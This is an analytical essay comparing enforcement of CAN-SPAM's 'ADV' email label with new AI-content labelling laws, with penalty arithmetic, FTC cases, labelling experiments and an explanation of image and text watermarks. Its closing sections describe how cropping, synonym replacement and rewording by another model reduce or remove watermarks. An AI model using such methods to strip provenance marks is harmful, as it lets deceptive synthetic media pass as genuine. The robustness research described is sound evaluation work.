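Suppose that a label would cost a seller $200 in lost sales and that the penalty for omitting it is $10,000. If the chance of a penalty is 0.5 percent, the expected penalty is $50 and the seller leaves the label out. At 5 percent, the expected penalty is $500 and the seller labels. The break-even chance is $200 / $10,000, or 2 percent. Legislators who cannot raise the chance of a penalty can raise the penalty instead. At 0.5 percent, a penalty above $40,000 would be enough, but only for sellers who could pay it.

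How much a sender loses by labelling an email "ADV" depends on how others respond to the label. The sender loses nothing if everybody ignores it, but loses most of the audience if every provider sends labelled mail to the junk folder. Senders therefore have a stronger reason to omit the label when it is more useful to recipients who want to avoid advertising.

For somebody already committing fraud, only the extra penalty for omitting the label affects the decision to label, since the penalties for the fraud itself apply either way. Suppose that a swindler has a 5 percent chance of having to pay $10,000 for false headers and false claims, and that omitting the label adds another $1,000. Labelling would reduce the expected penalty by 5 percent of $1,000, or $50, but it would cost at least $200 in sales, and probably much more, because the fraud depends on deceiving the recipient.

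Even the $50 figure holds only if the swindler can pay. In March 2005, the operators of a business called Phoenix Avatar settled an FTC case by agreeing to a judgment of $230,000. The FTC suspended all but $20,000 of it because they could not afford the rest, so they could not have paid a further fine for missing labels either.

The condition considers only financial motives, but some firms follow rules because their lawyers tell them to or because they don't want to look like spammers. It therefore underestimates how much established companies label, and is most accurate for the people the law was meant to catch.

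### Whom the authorities caught

The FTC had brought 20 CAN-SPAM cases by December 2005, two years after the law passed. The Justice Department, state attorneys general and internet providers had brought more than 30 others. Nobody knows how many spammers there were, so *p* cannot be calculated from these numbers, but spammers had several ways to keep it low.

Most spammers sent their mail through other people's computers. A spammer would plant software on thousands of home machines, which sent the messages without their owners' knowledge, so tracing a message led to a stranger's home. The email system did not require accurate information about a message's origin, and companies that registered website names seldom checked who was buying them. In one case, the defendants had registered their sites to a nonexistent Canadian address. The FTC had no power to compel foreign companies to answer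 its questions. Creaghan Harry, an American spammer, sent mail through computers around the world, gave a Swedish contact address and forwarded the proceeds to Latvia. The FTC still caught him, and he agreed to pay $485,000.

Tracing payments worked better than tracing emails, because a seller has to be reachable by customers. The FTC used this approach to enforce the "SEXUALLY-EXPLICIT:" label. After two cases earlier in the year, the authorities sued seven companies on 20 July 2005, which all paid affiliates to promote pornographic websites by email. Four settled at once for a total of $1.15 million, according to eWeek's *FTC Targets X-Rated Spam* (2005), while TJ Web Productions, Cyberheat and Impulse Media went to court. Jonathan Kraden, an FTC lawyer, said that this "top-down approach" would bring the industry into compliance. John Mozena, a co-founder of an anti-spam group, said that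 Congress had given the agency the power to investigate but not the resources.

One finding does not fit the view that outlaws never label. In 2005 a major internet provider examined two months of sexually oriented email before filtering it and told the FTC that 25 percent carried the required label. That is poor compliance for a rule backed by prison terms, but far more than an industry of determined lawbreakers would produce. Some pornographers evidently thought the risk of a penalty outweighed the loss of customers.

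The largest penalties since then have been against identifiable businesses. In 2006 the marketing firm Jumpstart Technologies paid $900,000, a record at the time, for disguising advertisements as personal messages from recipients' friends (Mark, *FTC Slaps Spammer With Record Fine*, 2006). A unit of the credit bureau Experian agreed to pay $650,000 for sending marketing emails without a proper opt-out (Claims Journal, *FTC Fines Experian Unit for Spamming Consumers*, 2023). In August 2024 the security-camera maker Verkada agreed to pay $2.95 million, which the FTC called the largest penalty it had obtained for a CAN-SPAM violation.

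Verkada had sent more than 30 million commercial emails over three years, so the penalty comes to less than ten cents per message, whereas the law allows tens of thousands of dollars. The complaint concerned missing opt-outs, ignored requests to unsubscribe and a missing postal address, and the FTC's announcement did not mention the advertising notice. Such cases are also rare, as Seligman (2024) noted in *FTC Gets Record Penalty in CAN-SPAM Enforcement Action*. For a company that only omitted the notice, both the probability of a fine (*p*) and its size (*F*) have been very small.

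### The same argument about AI

The Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, has applied nearly all of this reasoning to AI. In *Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short*, Lisinska and Castro (2024) argued that people who want to deceive can strip a watermark from a file, use an open-source model that never adds one or generate the content in a country with no labelling law. A missing watermark therefore does not show that a person made the content. Viewers who get used to labels may assume that it does and trust an unlabelled fake more than they otherwise would, which is the confusion that the FTC expected "ADV" to cause.

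Lisinska and Castro also noted that labels can hurt honest users. Readers may distrust a careful, accurate report because it is labeled as AI-written, while a misleading article by a person carries no such warning. In the condition above, *L* is therefore positive even for people with nothing to hide. They recommended voluntary labels for trustworthy content of every kind, and separate laws against particular harms such as sexual deepfakes.

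More recent critics disagree about the remedy. The human rights group WITNESS wrote in July 2026 that the European Union's code of practice leaves a major gap around models that people often use to make some of the most harmful content. WITNESS wants stricter rules and sees the gap as a reason to extend mandatory labelling. In UniSC's *New EU laws make AI content labels compulsory*, published in August 2026, Australian researchers warned that the new labels might make deepfakes harder to spot. They advised people to look for other signs, such as inconsistent facial movements.

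The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, argues that technically impossible mandates create an "illusion of safety". It would rather punish people proven to have distributed deepfakes maliciously. This would penalize the harm itself, but the authorities would still have to find the distributor, which was the FTC's main difficulty with spam. The Sun (Malaysia)'s *Labelling boosts transparency but laws must follow* quoted the Malaysian academic Mahyuddin Daud as saying in July 2025 that a labelling law would have little effect without strong enforcement. He proposed fines tied to revenue and a legal duty to detect and remove harmful AI content, both for platforms, which are much easier to find than their users.

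Penalties under the new laws look large enough to make labelling worthwhile for companies that a regulator can reach. If labelling would lose a company €200, a one-in-75,000 chance of the EU's maximum fine of €15 million would offset that loss, though the Verkada case shows that actual penalties can fall far below the maximum. Smashing Magazine's *New EU Guidelines For AI Labelling* (2026) puts South Korea's fine at roughly $20,000 per violation, so a $200 loss would require at least a 1 percent chance of a fine. That chance is zero until the government starts imposing fines.

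### Which AI users resemble spammers

A criminal who clones a grandson's voice to ask his grandmother for bail money is in much the same position as the spammer. A spoken notice that AI generated the call would end the fraud, and the theft already carries a heavier penalty than the missing label. A propagandist who fakes a politician's confession from abroad also needs the audience to believe it, and may be impossible to fine. The FTC's argument applies almost unchanged to both, and a legal duty to label is unlikely to influence them.

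In cases of harassment, a label can fail even with full compliance, a problem the spam precedent does not cover. As Lisinska and Castro pointed out, a deepfake made to humiliate someone may have its intended effect even if everyone knows that it is fake. The harasser may therefore lose little by labelling it and could comply with the law while doing the same damage.

Most people who use AI are not trying to deceive anyone. Lisinska and Castro themselves wrote that most output from these systems is "beneficial and harmless", whereas Congress believed that most unsolicited commercial email was fraudulent or deceptive. This difference is the largest weakness in the comparison. If most producers are honest, the labelling rate for AI content as a whole could be far higher than spam's, even if hardly any fraudsters label. That overall rate would be a poor measure of whether the law had reduced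 deception.

Not all honest users will label, however. Suppose the law requires an illustrator to disclose that AI made a picture, but the illustrator expects to lose a $200 commission by doing so, and hardly anyone checks. The illustrator faces the same calculation as the seller with a 0.5 percent chance of a $10,000 penalty. The closest precedents are the British organisations that considered themselves law-abiding but didn't identify their advertising, and the newsletter publishers in Arial Software's survey, two-thirds of whom broke at least one CAN-SPAM rule. Regulators can find people like these, unlike spammers who hide behind strangers' computers, so checking more often could change their behaviour.

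The calculation also changes if the AI system adds the mark automatically. An email sender avoided the label by doing nothing, but an AI user has to remove the mark or find a system that doesn't add one. If avoiding the mark takes effort worth *c*, the user leaves it in place when *L* < *p* × *F* + *c*. The illustrator, with $200 at stake and an expected penalty of $50, leaves it in place only if avoiding it takes more than $150 worth of time and trouble. A professional fraudster can spread the cost of a removal tool over thousands of files, so *c* is close to zero for each file.

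## The view that a partly obeyed label still helps

A label that swindlers ignore may still be worth having if honest people use it. Jon Leibowitz, the FTC commissioner who voted against the 2005 report on the "ADV" label, based his dissent on this point. He accepted that the label would hardly reduce fraud or help investigators, but argued that Congress had asked about it to give people a convenient way of handling advertisements from lawful firms.

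### Sorting lawful mail

With "ADV" in the subject line, recipients could set advertisements aside for later, judge them one by one or delete them all at once. Leibowitz cited the debates in Congress, where senators who backed the idea spoke of labelling all commercial email, not only the deceptive kind. He also noted that lawful marketers, some of whom supported the Act's rules against fraud, had threatened to block the whole bill over the label, fearing that people would not read mail marked "ADV". Their opposition suggests that they expected to comply and expected recipients to use the label.

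Survey evidence on whether people wanted to avoid lawful advertising was mixed. Leibowitz cited a survey in which 82 percent of respondents considered unsolicited bulk email unwelcome even from legitimate businesses. The majority quoted a senator who said the Direct Marketing Association, a trade body, had found that 37 percent of consumers had bought something because of such email. Both figures can be right, since a person may buy something because of one email and still not want the others.

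Better filters made the label more useful for sorting. In the earlier example of 1,000 unsolicited advertisements, 100 were honest and labelled, and 900 were fraudulent and unlabelled. Without a filter, 10 percent of the advertisements in the inbox carry the label. If a filter stops 95 percent of the fraudulent ones, 45 of them arrive alongside the 100 honest ones, and 69 percent of the advertisements in the inbox carry the label.

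The majority feared that internet providers would send everything marked "ADV" to the junk folder. Leibowitz replied that very few providers had filtered on the label under the state laws and that there was no reason to expect them to start. This is the weakest part of the dissent, because providers had little to gain from filtering on a label that hardly any messages carried. A national rule that lawful marketers obeyed would have given them more reason to filter.

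Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour agreed with Leibowitz about the label's usefulness and what Congress wanted, but voted with the majority. She thought the report should have said more about people who wanted no unsolicited advertising at all. But they could already use personal filters, lists of approved senders and settings that blocked everyone outside their address book, which she considered acceptable. The two commissioners therefore differed mainly on how much a label would add to these tools.

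Consumer groups saw the label as second best. The Consumer Federation of America had wanted firms to get consent before sending any commercial email, and its representative said that since they had lost that argument, "the least we can do is label". Linda Sherry of Consumer Action expected the "ADV" label to help people recognise firms that followed the rules. Recipients might then feel safer unsubscribing, which many avoided for fear of attracting more spam. Sherry acknowledged the objections that a label wouldn't stop bad actors and might make spam look legitimate.

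### The same case for AI media

Applied to AI, the argument is that most synthetic media comes from ordinary users and businesses, who want a picture for a post or a voice for an advertisement and will label it if the law tells them to. Even Lisinska and Castro, who oppose mandatory labels, accept that most AI output is harmless. On this view, viewers benefit from learning the origin of those items even if fraudsters don't label theirs.

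The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group whose representative had supported "ADV" in 2005, takes a similar position on AI. Villegas Bravo (2024) wrote for the group in *Demystifying Generative AI Disclosures* that disclosure serves two limited goals. It tells viewers that they may need to check what they see, and it creates evidence for people who later want to enforce their rights. A person defamed by a fake video, for example, could show a judge that AI had made it. The second benefit depends on whether the defamer used a tool that leaves a mark, so it is least available against the people most likely to cause harm.

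Critics objected that labels on political advertisements made voters trust the candidates less. Villegas Bravo answered that this loss of trust means the label is working, because viewers are responding to the use of AI, not to the disclosure. Her argument is reasonable for a fabricated scene, but less so for an accurate advertisement with AI-generated background music. She partly addressed this problem by asking for labels that specify which part is synthetic. She also conceded that patchy labelling leaves the public unsure what to believe.

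The public seems to want labels despite their faults. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) reports on five focus groups with 18 people from the United States and the European Union. After hearing that uploaders can lie, metadata is easily lost and detectors make mistakes, most participants still favoured labelling, and a few said that even imperfect labels were better than doing nothing. In the researchers' later survey, 75.7 percent of those who had seen posts with AI labels wanted such labels on real social networks, and 13.5 percent did not. Even people who are willing to label their own posts don't always manage it, though. One focus-group member had tried Instagram's option for declaring AI content and could not work out how to use it.

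### What a missing label tells the reader

The main objection to partial labelling is that people may assume unlabelled items are genuine. How reasonable that assumption is depends on the labelling rate. Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 images in a feed are AI-generated and that 30 percent of those carry a label. The reader sees 120 labelled images and 880 unlabelled ones, and 280 of the unlabelled images, or 31.8 percent, are AI-generated. Before labelling, the chance that any given image was AI-generated was 40 percent, so the missing label lowers it by only about eight points.

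In general, let *a* be the share of items that AI generated and *r* the labelling rate, and assume that nobody labels human-made items by mistake. Unlabelled AI items then make up *a*(1 − *r*) of the feed and human-made items make up 1 − *a*. The chance that an unlabelled item is AI-generated is

*a*(1 − *r*) / (*a*(1 − *r*) + 1 − *a*).

The table gives this chance for three different feeds.

| Labelling rate | AI share 10% | AI share 40% | AI share 80% |
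|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9% | 39.8% | 79.8% |
| 30% | 7.2% | 31.8% | 73.7% |
| 60% | 4.3% | 21.1% | 61.5% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 6.3% | 28.6% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 3.8% |

A missing label is weak evidence that an item is not AI-generated unless compliance is high, and the more AI content there is, the higher compliance has to be. To halve the chance that an unlabelled item is AI-generated from 40 to 20 percent, people must label 62.5 percent of AI items, and to halve it from 80 to 40 percent, they must label 83 percent. If false labels are rare, a label that is present is just as informative when people label 1 percent of AI items as when they label 99 percent, so Leibowitz's argument does not need high compliance.

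The formula treats all AI items alike, but deceivers label less than other people. Suppose that 40 of the 400 AI images are deceptive and 1 percent of those carry a label, while the other 360 are harmless and 90 percent of those do. The overall labelling rate is 81 percent, and the chance that an unlabelled image comes from AI falls from 40 to about 11 percent. Yet the chance that it is a *deceptive* AI image rises from 4 to 5.9 percent, because the labels have removed mostly harmless images from the unlabelled group. The FTC made the same point about fraud in email. Someone who relaxes on seeing no label is therefore wrong about the danger, even though the image probably did not come from AI.

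### How readers treat unlabelled items

Psychologists first studied this problem with fact-checks. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 5,271 Americans 12 true and 12 false headlines. For some participants, half the false headlines carried Facebook's warning at the time, "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning lowered a headline's perceived accuracy by about 0.03. Participants rated headlines without a warning about 0.01 higher than a group that saw the same headlines with no warnings on any of them. When the researchers asked some participants what a missing warning meant, 21.5 percent said fact-checkers had verified the story.

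In a second experiment, researchers asked 1,568 people whether they would share various headlines. Without any stamps, participants were willing to share 29.8 percent of the false headlines. When three-quarters of the false headlines carried a large red "FALSE" stamp, participants were willing to share 16.1 percent of the stamped ones but 36.2 percent of the unstamped ones. When the researchers also stamped three-quarters of the true headlines "TRUE", the increase for unstamped false headlines became a slight decrease, because a missing stamp now clearly meant that nobody had checked the headline.

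David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that it is "actually perfectly rational" to infer that an unlabeled headline is more likely to be true, and the arithmetic supports him. In the second experiment, half the headlines were false, but only four of the 20 unstamped ones were. A participant who knew the mix should have lowered the chance that an unstamped headline was false from 50 to 20 percent. Willingness to share rose by six points, which looks modest by comparison, so these results do not prove that people overestimate a missing label. The harm comes from the four false headlines that also benefit from having no stamp.

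The most direct test for AI labels is *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan. In April 2025 they showed 877 German Instagram users six news photographs and six images that AI had made or altered, and asked whether each event had really happened. One group saw no labels. The other two saw labels on three of the six AI images, which read "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. These labels lowered belief in the images that carried them by 0.27 and 0.28 standard deviations respectively, a small to medium effect. Seeing labels also raised belief in the unlabelled images by 0.057 standard deviations.

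The increase in belief was statistically significant for real photographs, where more belief is desirable. For unlabelled AI images it was about half as large and could have been due to chance, but the sample was too small to show whether the two increases differ. The participants were skilled internet users with an average age of 31, so the study provides little evidence about older people.

Other experiments have had conflicting results on whether the effect exists. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which tested political news posts on 11,044 people, found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025), in *It Works When It Works*, found only limited evidence that seeing labelled images made people more likely to think a person had made the unlabelled ones. An experiment could easily miss an effect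 as small as the German one.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest using estimates like theirs to weigh the benefits of a labelling scheme against its costs. On their scale from 0 to 1, an "AI-generated" label lowered belief in an AI image by 0.091, and exposure to labels raised belief in an unlabelled image by 0.019. Average belief in AI images therefore falls if

*r* × 0.091 > (1 − *r*) × 0.019,

which holds once the labelling rate passes about 17 percent. This is encouraging for supporters of partial labelling, but it assumes that the spillover is the same at every labelling rate, and the experiment tested only one. It also gives a harmless illustration the same weight as a fake confession. If nearly all the labels go on illustrations, the average can fall while the fakes become slightly more believable.

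### Mistaking origin for truth

A more serious error appeared in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' survey of 1,354 people. Each participant judged 24 social media posts, six for each combination of a true or false claim with a human-made or AI-generated image. One group saw no labels. A second saw correct labels on every AI image. A third group saw posts in which one in three images was mislabelled, so that some AI images had no label and some human-made ones were marked "AI-Generated".

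In the second group, a missing label always meant that a person had made the image. It did not indicate whether the claim was true, because half the human-made images accompanied false claims. Even so, participants in the two groups that saw labels were more likely than those who saw none to believe false claims with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims with AI images. Labels helped slightly with false claims that used AI images. Participants correctly rejected 84.9 percent of these when the image had a label and 82.1 percent when it did not.

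Overall, the labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. On a standard measure of this ability, where zero means guessing, the score fell from 0.47 without labels to 0.41 with them, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. Participants in the third group kept relying on labels even though many were wrong, so unlabelled AI fakes gained credibility in that group. Perfect compliance would remove that problem, but people could still believe an old photograph with a false caption because it has no AI label.

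Several other studies found that labels reduce belief in accurate material. In *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, labels lowered belief in posts even when the claims were true. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) also found that a label made an article seem less accurate, though its wider effects were limited. That study used a random sample of British adults, which is better evidence than the paid volunteers in most of this research. In an experiment on science posts with more than 400 participants, the label made false posts more credible and correct ones less so, according to The Debrief.

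But Sanderson and colleagues found that labels changed what people thought about an image's origin without changing whether they thought it was true. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues got a similar result with text in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. They gave 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies, telling some that an AI model had written the text and others that a human expert had. Although 92 percent believed the label, it made no significant difference to how far the arguments changed their views, how accurate they thought the arguments were or whether they would share them. The type of content may explain some of the disagreement. A reader can judge an argument about student athletes' pay on its merits, whereas a news picture is persuasive largely because it seems to record an event.

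Distrust can also arise without a label. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI image. Many thought the real photograph was synthetic. People who believed the image came from AI were about 10 percentage points less interested in the outlet's newsletter and rated the outlet about 10 points lower, even when the photograph was authentic. Labels did little to correct such mistakes. Some people evidently doubt images even when they carry no label, which limits the implied-truth problem but does not help photographers whose real work is mistaken for AI.

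### What a label costs the person who uses it

Whether ordinary users will label depends partly on what they lose by doing so, the *L* in the earlier condition. For social media posts, that loss seems small. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans misleading AI images in two experiments in late 2023. In the first, an "AI-Generated" label reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations but had no significant effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on the post. The plain AI label had no significant effect on engagement in the second experiment either. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) compared three levels of label detail with 105 participants and found no difference in engagement, though a study that small could have missed a modest one.

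These are all stated intentions, and people may behave differently in a real feed. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also provides contrary evidence, finding that labels reduced willingness to share.

Disclosing AI use may hurt a poster more when the audience is judging the person and not just the post. *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures* (2026) asked 817 American adults to rate professional-looking portraits. They rated the AI-generated ones higher in quality than professional photographs of the same people, but disclosing that AI had made a picture lowered its rating. A jobseeker therefore does best by using an AI-generated picture without disclosing it.

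Partial labelling may add to this disadvantage. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which participants read Airbnb hosts' profiles, all written by people. Telling participants that AI had written a profile reduced their trust in the host only if they thought the profiles were a mixture of human and AI writing. A partly obeyed labelling law produces such a mixture, so the first people to comply may lose more trust than they would if everyone complied.

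The wording of the label involves a further trade-off. In the first experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues, "Manipulated" and "False" labels made people less willing to share a post, while "AI-Generated" did not. A neutral label is easier for honest users to accept because it hardly reduces engagement with their posts, but for the same reason it does little to slow the spread of a deceptive image. A harsher label might slow it more, but an illustrator would have good reason to refuse to put "Manipulated" on a harmless drawing.

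## The view that AI systems should mark their own output

CAN-SPAM left labeling to the sender, but an AI provider can program its system to mark every picture, recording or paragraph before the customer receives it. Supporters of machine-readable marks see this difference as the main reason the email record may be a poor guide to AI labeling.

Everything an image generator produces is AI-generated, so its provider can have software apply the mark automatically, without judging the content. A company that carried email in 2004, by contrast, could not reliably tell whether a message was an advertisement.

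### A short list of companies

Large AI providers trade under their own names, unlike spammers, whom nobody could count or easily trace. Few providers meet California's threshold of a million monthly users. ACS, an Australian association for computing professionals, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft had agreed to the EU's code of practice.

Regulators can also test a provider directly, which the FTC could not do with a spammer. The FTC had to wait for a message and then work out who had sent it. An inspector can open an account with an image generator, order 50 pictures and look for the mark in each. If the provider marks only 90 percent of its output, the chance that all 50 carry the mark is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. The chance of a penalty (*p*) in the earlier condition for when it pays to label, *L* < *p* × *F*, is therefore high for any provider that a regulator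 inspects.

The provider's loss from marking (*L*) seems small but not zero. OpenAI reported no practically meaningful drop in its Astra model's performance when it added a text watermark, yet it switched the watermark on by default only in the European Union. Rijo (2026) reported in October, in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, that developers elsewhere who build on OpenAI's models can turn it on, and that nothing changes for ordinary ChatGPT users outside the EU. Anthropic marks text from its Claude models on its website, in its coding tool and through partner cloud services, according to the software news site InfoQ (2026). OpenAI's choice suggests that at least one large provider would mark less text if no law required it.

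### Metadata

Metadata is the simplest kind of mark. The generator records in the file that AI made it, perhaps with the provider's name and the date, and any program built to look for this record can find it. OpenAI began adding such data to its images in 2024, using a standard called C2PA, which also lets the provider sign the record.

Such metadata is precise and easy to add, but it is stored alongside the image data rather than in it. A screenshot copies the pixels into a new file and leaves the old file's metadata behind. Text also loses its metadata when someone copies and pastes it. Villegas Bravo noted that audio keeps its metadata more reliably, because people usually pass on the original file to preserve the sound quality. Social networks may also remove metadata from uploads. Much of this loss is accidental, so people will often publish unmarked files without meaning to hide anything.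 Providers therefore tend to add a watermark as well.

### Watermarks in images and sound

Google DeepMind's SynthID is a family of watermarks for different media. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe the version for pictures, which uses two neural networks:

1. The image generator finishes the picture as usual.
2. The first network, the encoder, changes the pixels slightly, in a pattern too faint for people to see.
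3. Someone shares the picture, and an app perhaps compresses or crops it.
4. The second network, the decoder, examines the picture and gives it a score. If the score passes a threshold, the software reports a watermark.

The engineers train the encoder and decoder together. They distort the training pictures between encoding and decoding in the ways that ordinary apps do, so the encoder learns patterns that the decoder can still read. They then run the decoder on many unmarked pictures and set the threshold to limit how many it wrongly flags. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, a platform that checked a billion human-made photographs would wrongly flag a million.

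A stronger watermark is easier to read after the picture is damaged, but easier to see. During development, DeepMind's staff compared marked and unmarked copies side by side and aimed for a watermark so faint that they could pick out the marked copy only about half the time, no better than guessing. A watermark can also carry a hidden message, such as which model made the picture, but a longer message is harder to recover.

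SynthID adds the pattern after the picture is finished, so it works with any generator, including other companies'. Other methods mark the picture as it is generated. Image generators typically start from random noise and refine it into a picture, so some methods hide a pattern in that noise. Others retrain the generator's final stage so that everything it produces carries the mark. SynthID marks sound by altering the waveform.

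### Watermarks in text

A text watermark has to affect the choice of words, because text has no pixels to adjust. Language models write one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and 200 tokens make roughly 150 words. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one partly at random.

Adobe credits one of the foundational methods to John Kirchenbauer and colleagues, who published it in 2023. Before choosing each token, the software uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. The division changes at every step, so readers notice no pattern. Anyone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens in the text.

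Let *T* be the number of tokens, *g* the number that came from the favoured list, and *γ* that list's share of the vocabulary. A person writing without the key should use about *γT* green tokens by chance. The test measures how far the actual count exceeds that number, in standard deviations:

*z* = (*g* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*)).

In a passage of 200 tokens, with a green list that covers half the vocabulary, chance would give about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. If the passage contains 140, *z* is 40 / 7.1, or 5.7. Fewer than one human-written passage in ten million would score that high, so the detector reports a watermark. If someone then rewrites the passage and only 110 green tokens remain, *z* falls to 1.4, which about one human-written passage in twelve would reach. A detector that reported a watermark at that score would wrongly flag far too many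 human-written passages, so it can't report one here.

With a false positive rate of one in 1,000, the threshold is a *z* of about 3.1. If 70 percent of the tokens are green, *z* equals 0.4√*T*, and a passage can be expected to reach the threshold at about 60 tokens. If rewriting cuts the green share to 55 percent, *z* falls to 0.1√*T*, and the passage needs about 960 tokens. The mark is therefore hard to detect in short messages, even unedited ones. The EU code requires marks only on text longer than 200 tokens, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*.

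Favouring a list of words can make the writing slightly worse. The large providers have adopted methods that avoid this by leaving the model's probabilities unchanged on average and using the key to replace the random draw. *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (Fan Xiaoli 樊晓丽, 2026), an interview with the lead researcher on OpenAI's *textGrain* watermark, gives a simplified example. A model completing "The weather today is" is equally likely to choose "warm" or "cold". Half of all possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70 percent, and the other half lower it to 30 percent. The odds are still even across all keys, but somebody who knows which key was used can check whether the text favours the words that key makes more likely.

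*Keyrings and TextOrca*, published by the French AI company Mistral on 2 December 2026, compares marking AI output to tossing a coin with a secret random-number generator. The owner of the secret can replay the sequence of heads and tails, which looks fair to everyone else. An ordinary coin would match twelve of those tosses in a row only about once in 4,000 tries.

In the Meta paper *TextSeal2*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) list watermarks in use from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, along with Meta's own published method. They tested several on 200-token answers from the same open model. At a false positive rate of one in 1,000, the detectors found 81 to 91 percent of the marked answers.

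Those results came from models run in the simplest way. To save time, a service can have a small model draft several tokens and a large one accept or replace them. With this shortcut, detection of Google's SynthID-Text fell from 89 to 50 percent, while detection of Meta's new method fell only from 91 to 89 percent. Meta was testing its competitors' products, and Mistral's comparison two months later put Mistral's method ahead of Meta's. The companies' rankings are less convincing than their shared finding that detectors miss some marked text even before anybody edits it.

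OpenAI's figures are similar. With a target false positive rate of 1 percent, its detector found the watermark in about 80 percent of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95 percent of 400-token ones. Detection was "substantially lower" where the model had less choice of words, as in mathematics, because the key can't influence the choice when only one token can correctly come next.

### Who can read the marks

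A machine-readable mark helps only those who have the software to read it. In October 2025, Google's image checker was available only to "trusted testers". On 7 October 2026, Google opened a website where anyone can check a picture, video or sound file for SynthID. The site recognizes marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow (Simons, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, 2026). Google says more than 180 billion items have been marked (gen-ai.news, *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks*, 2026).

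*Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the detector's website forbids bulk queries. A journalist can check one suspicious video there, but a researcher could not use it to measure how much of a social network's feed is AI-generated. A clean result means only that the software found none of the marks it recognizes, so an AI-generated file from a company outside those four would also come back clean.

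The public has much less access to detection tools for text. OpenAI lets only approved researchers and expert organisations use its text detector, citing the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations". A teacher who suspects that a student used AI to write an essay may therefore have no way to check for a mark that the law required the provider to add.

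Internet providers had little reason to look for "ADV" because so few messages carried it. By contrast, billions of AI-generated files carry a mark, but most people who see them have no convenient way to check for it. Automatic checks by platforms would remove that obstacle. Gowal and colleagues designed their system for such checks because they expect software to read marks far more often than it adds them.

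### What ordinary use does to a watermark

Most people who damage a watermark do so by accident, when they crop a picture to fit a post or ask another AI tool to change the background. *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (Lee and Cho, 2026) tested eight research watermarks against five AI editing tools, none of which was meant to remove a mark. It separately tested them against seven other distortions, including compression, blur and changes in brightness.

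Seven of the eight marks survived the edit almost every time. The eighth, an early method called Tree-Ring, was readable in only 63 to 80 percent of edited pictures, and in 36 to 47 percent after a further distortion. After five edits in a row, Tree-Ring was detectable in 6 percent of pictures, while five of the other marks were still detectable in all of them. These results show that a well-designed image mark can survive ordinary AI editing, but they are little evidence about Google's SynthID, which was not among the eight.

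Watermarks can also survive cropping. *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (2026) reports that software could detect Stable Signature, a watermark built into an image generator, with over 90 percent accuracy after cropping removed 90 percent of the picture.

Watermarks in text are more fragile. According to Fan, OpenAI's detector found the watermark in 92 percent of one set of 400-token passages. Replacing 10 percent of the words with synonyms cut the detection rate to 66 percent, and replacing 25 percent cut it to 17 percent.

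The fall is sharp because in many methods the rule for each token depends on the tokens just before it, so changing one word also spoils the evidence from the next few. If the rule depends on the previous three tokens, a token counts as evidence only if it and those three are unchanged. Replacing a tenth of the tokens at random then leaves 0.9⁴, or 66 percent, of the evidence intact, and replacing a quarter leaves 0.75⁴, or 32 percent. A passage that began with a *z* of 5.7 would fall to about 3.7 in the first case, still above the 3.1 threshold, and to about 1.8 in the second, below it.

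Someone can remove a text mark by having another AI model reword the text, without choosing words one at a time. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026), another study from Meta, tested this on marked answers of about 360 tokens. Rewording removed the mark in 70 to 95 percent of cases, depending on the method, even though the second model had no access to the detector. Replacing a tenth of the words removed it in only 2 to 34 percent of cases.

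| Mark | What happened to the content | Share still detected |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring (Lee and Cho) | One AI edit | 63–80% |
| Tree-Ring (Lee and Cho) | One AI edit, then one distortion | 36–47% |
| Seven other image marks (Lee and Cho) | One AI edit | 99–100% |
| Seven other image marks (Lee and Cho) | One AI edit, then one distortion | 80% to over 99% |
| textGrain, 400 tokens (Fan) | 10% of words replaced | 66% |
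| textGrain, 400 tokens (Fan) | 25% of words replaced | 17% |
| Four versions of text marks (Milis and colleagues) | 10% of words replaced | 66% to over 98% |
| Four versions of text marks (Milis and colleagues) | Another model reworded the text | 5–30% |

The rows are not a strict ranking, because Milis and colleagues allowed one false positive in 1,000 and Lee and Cho aimed for one in 100.

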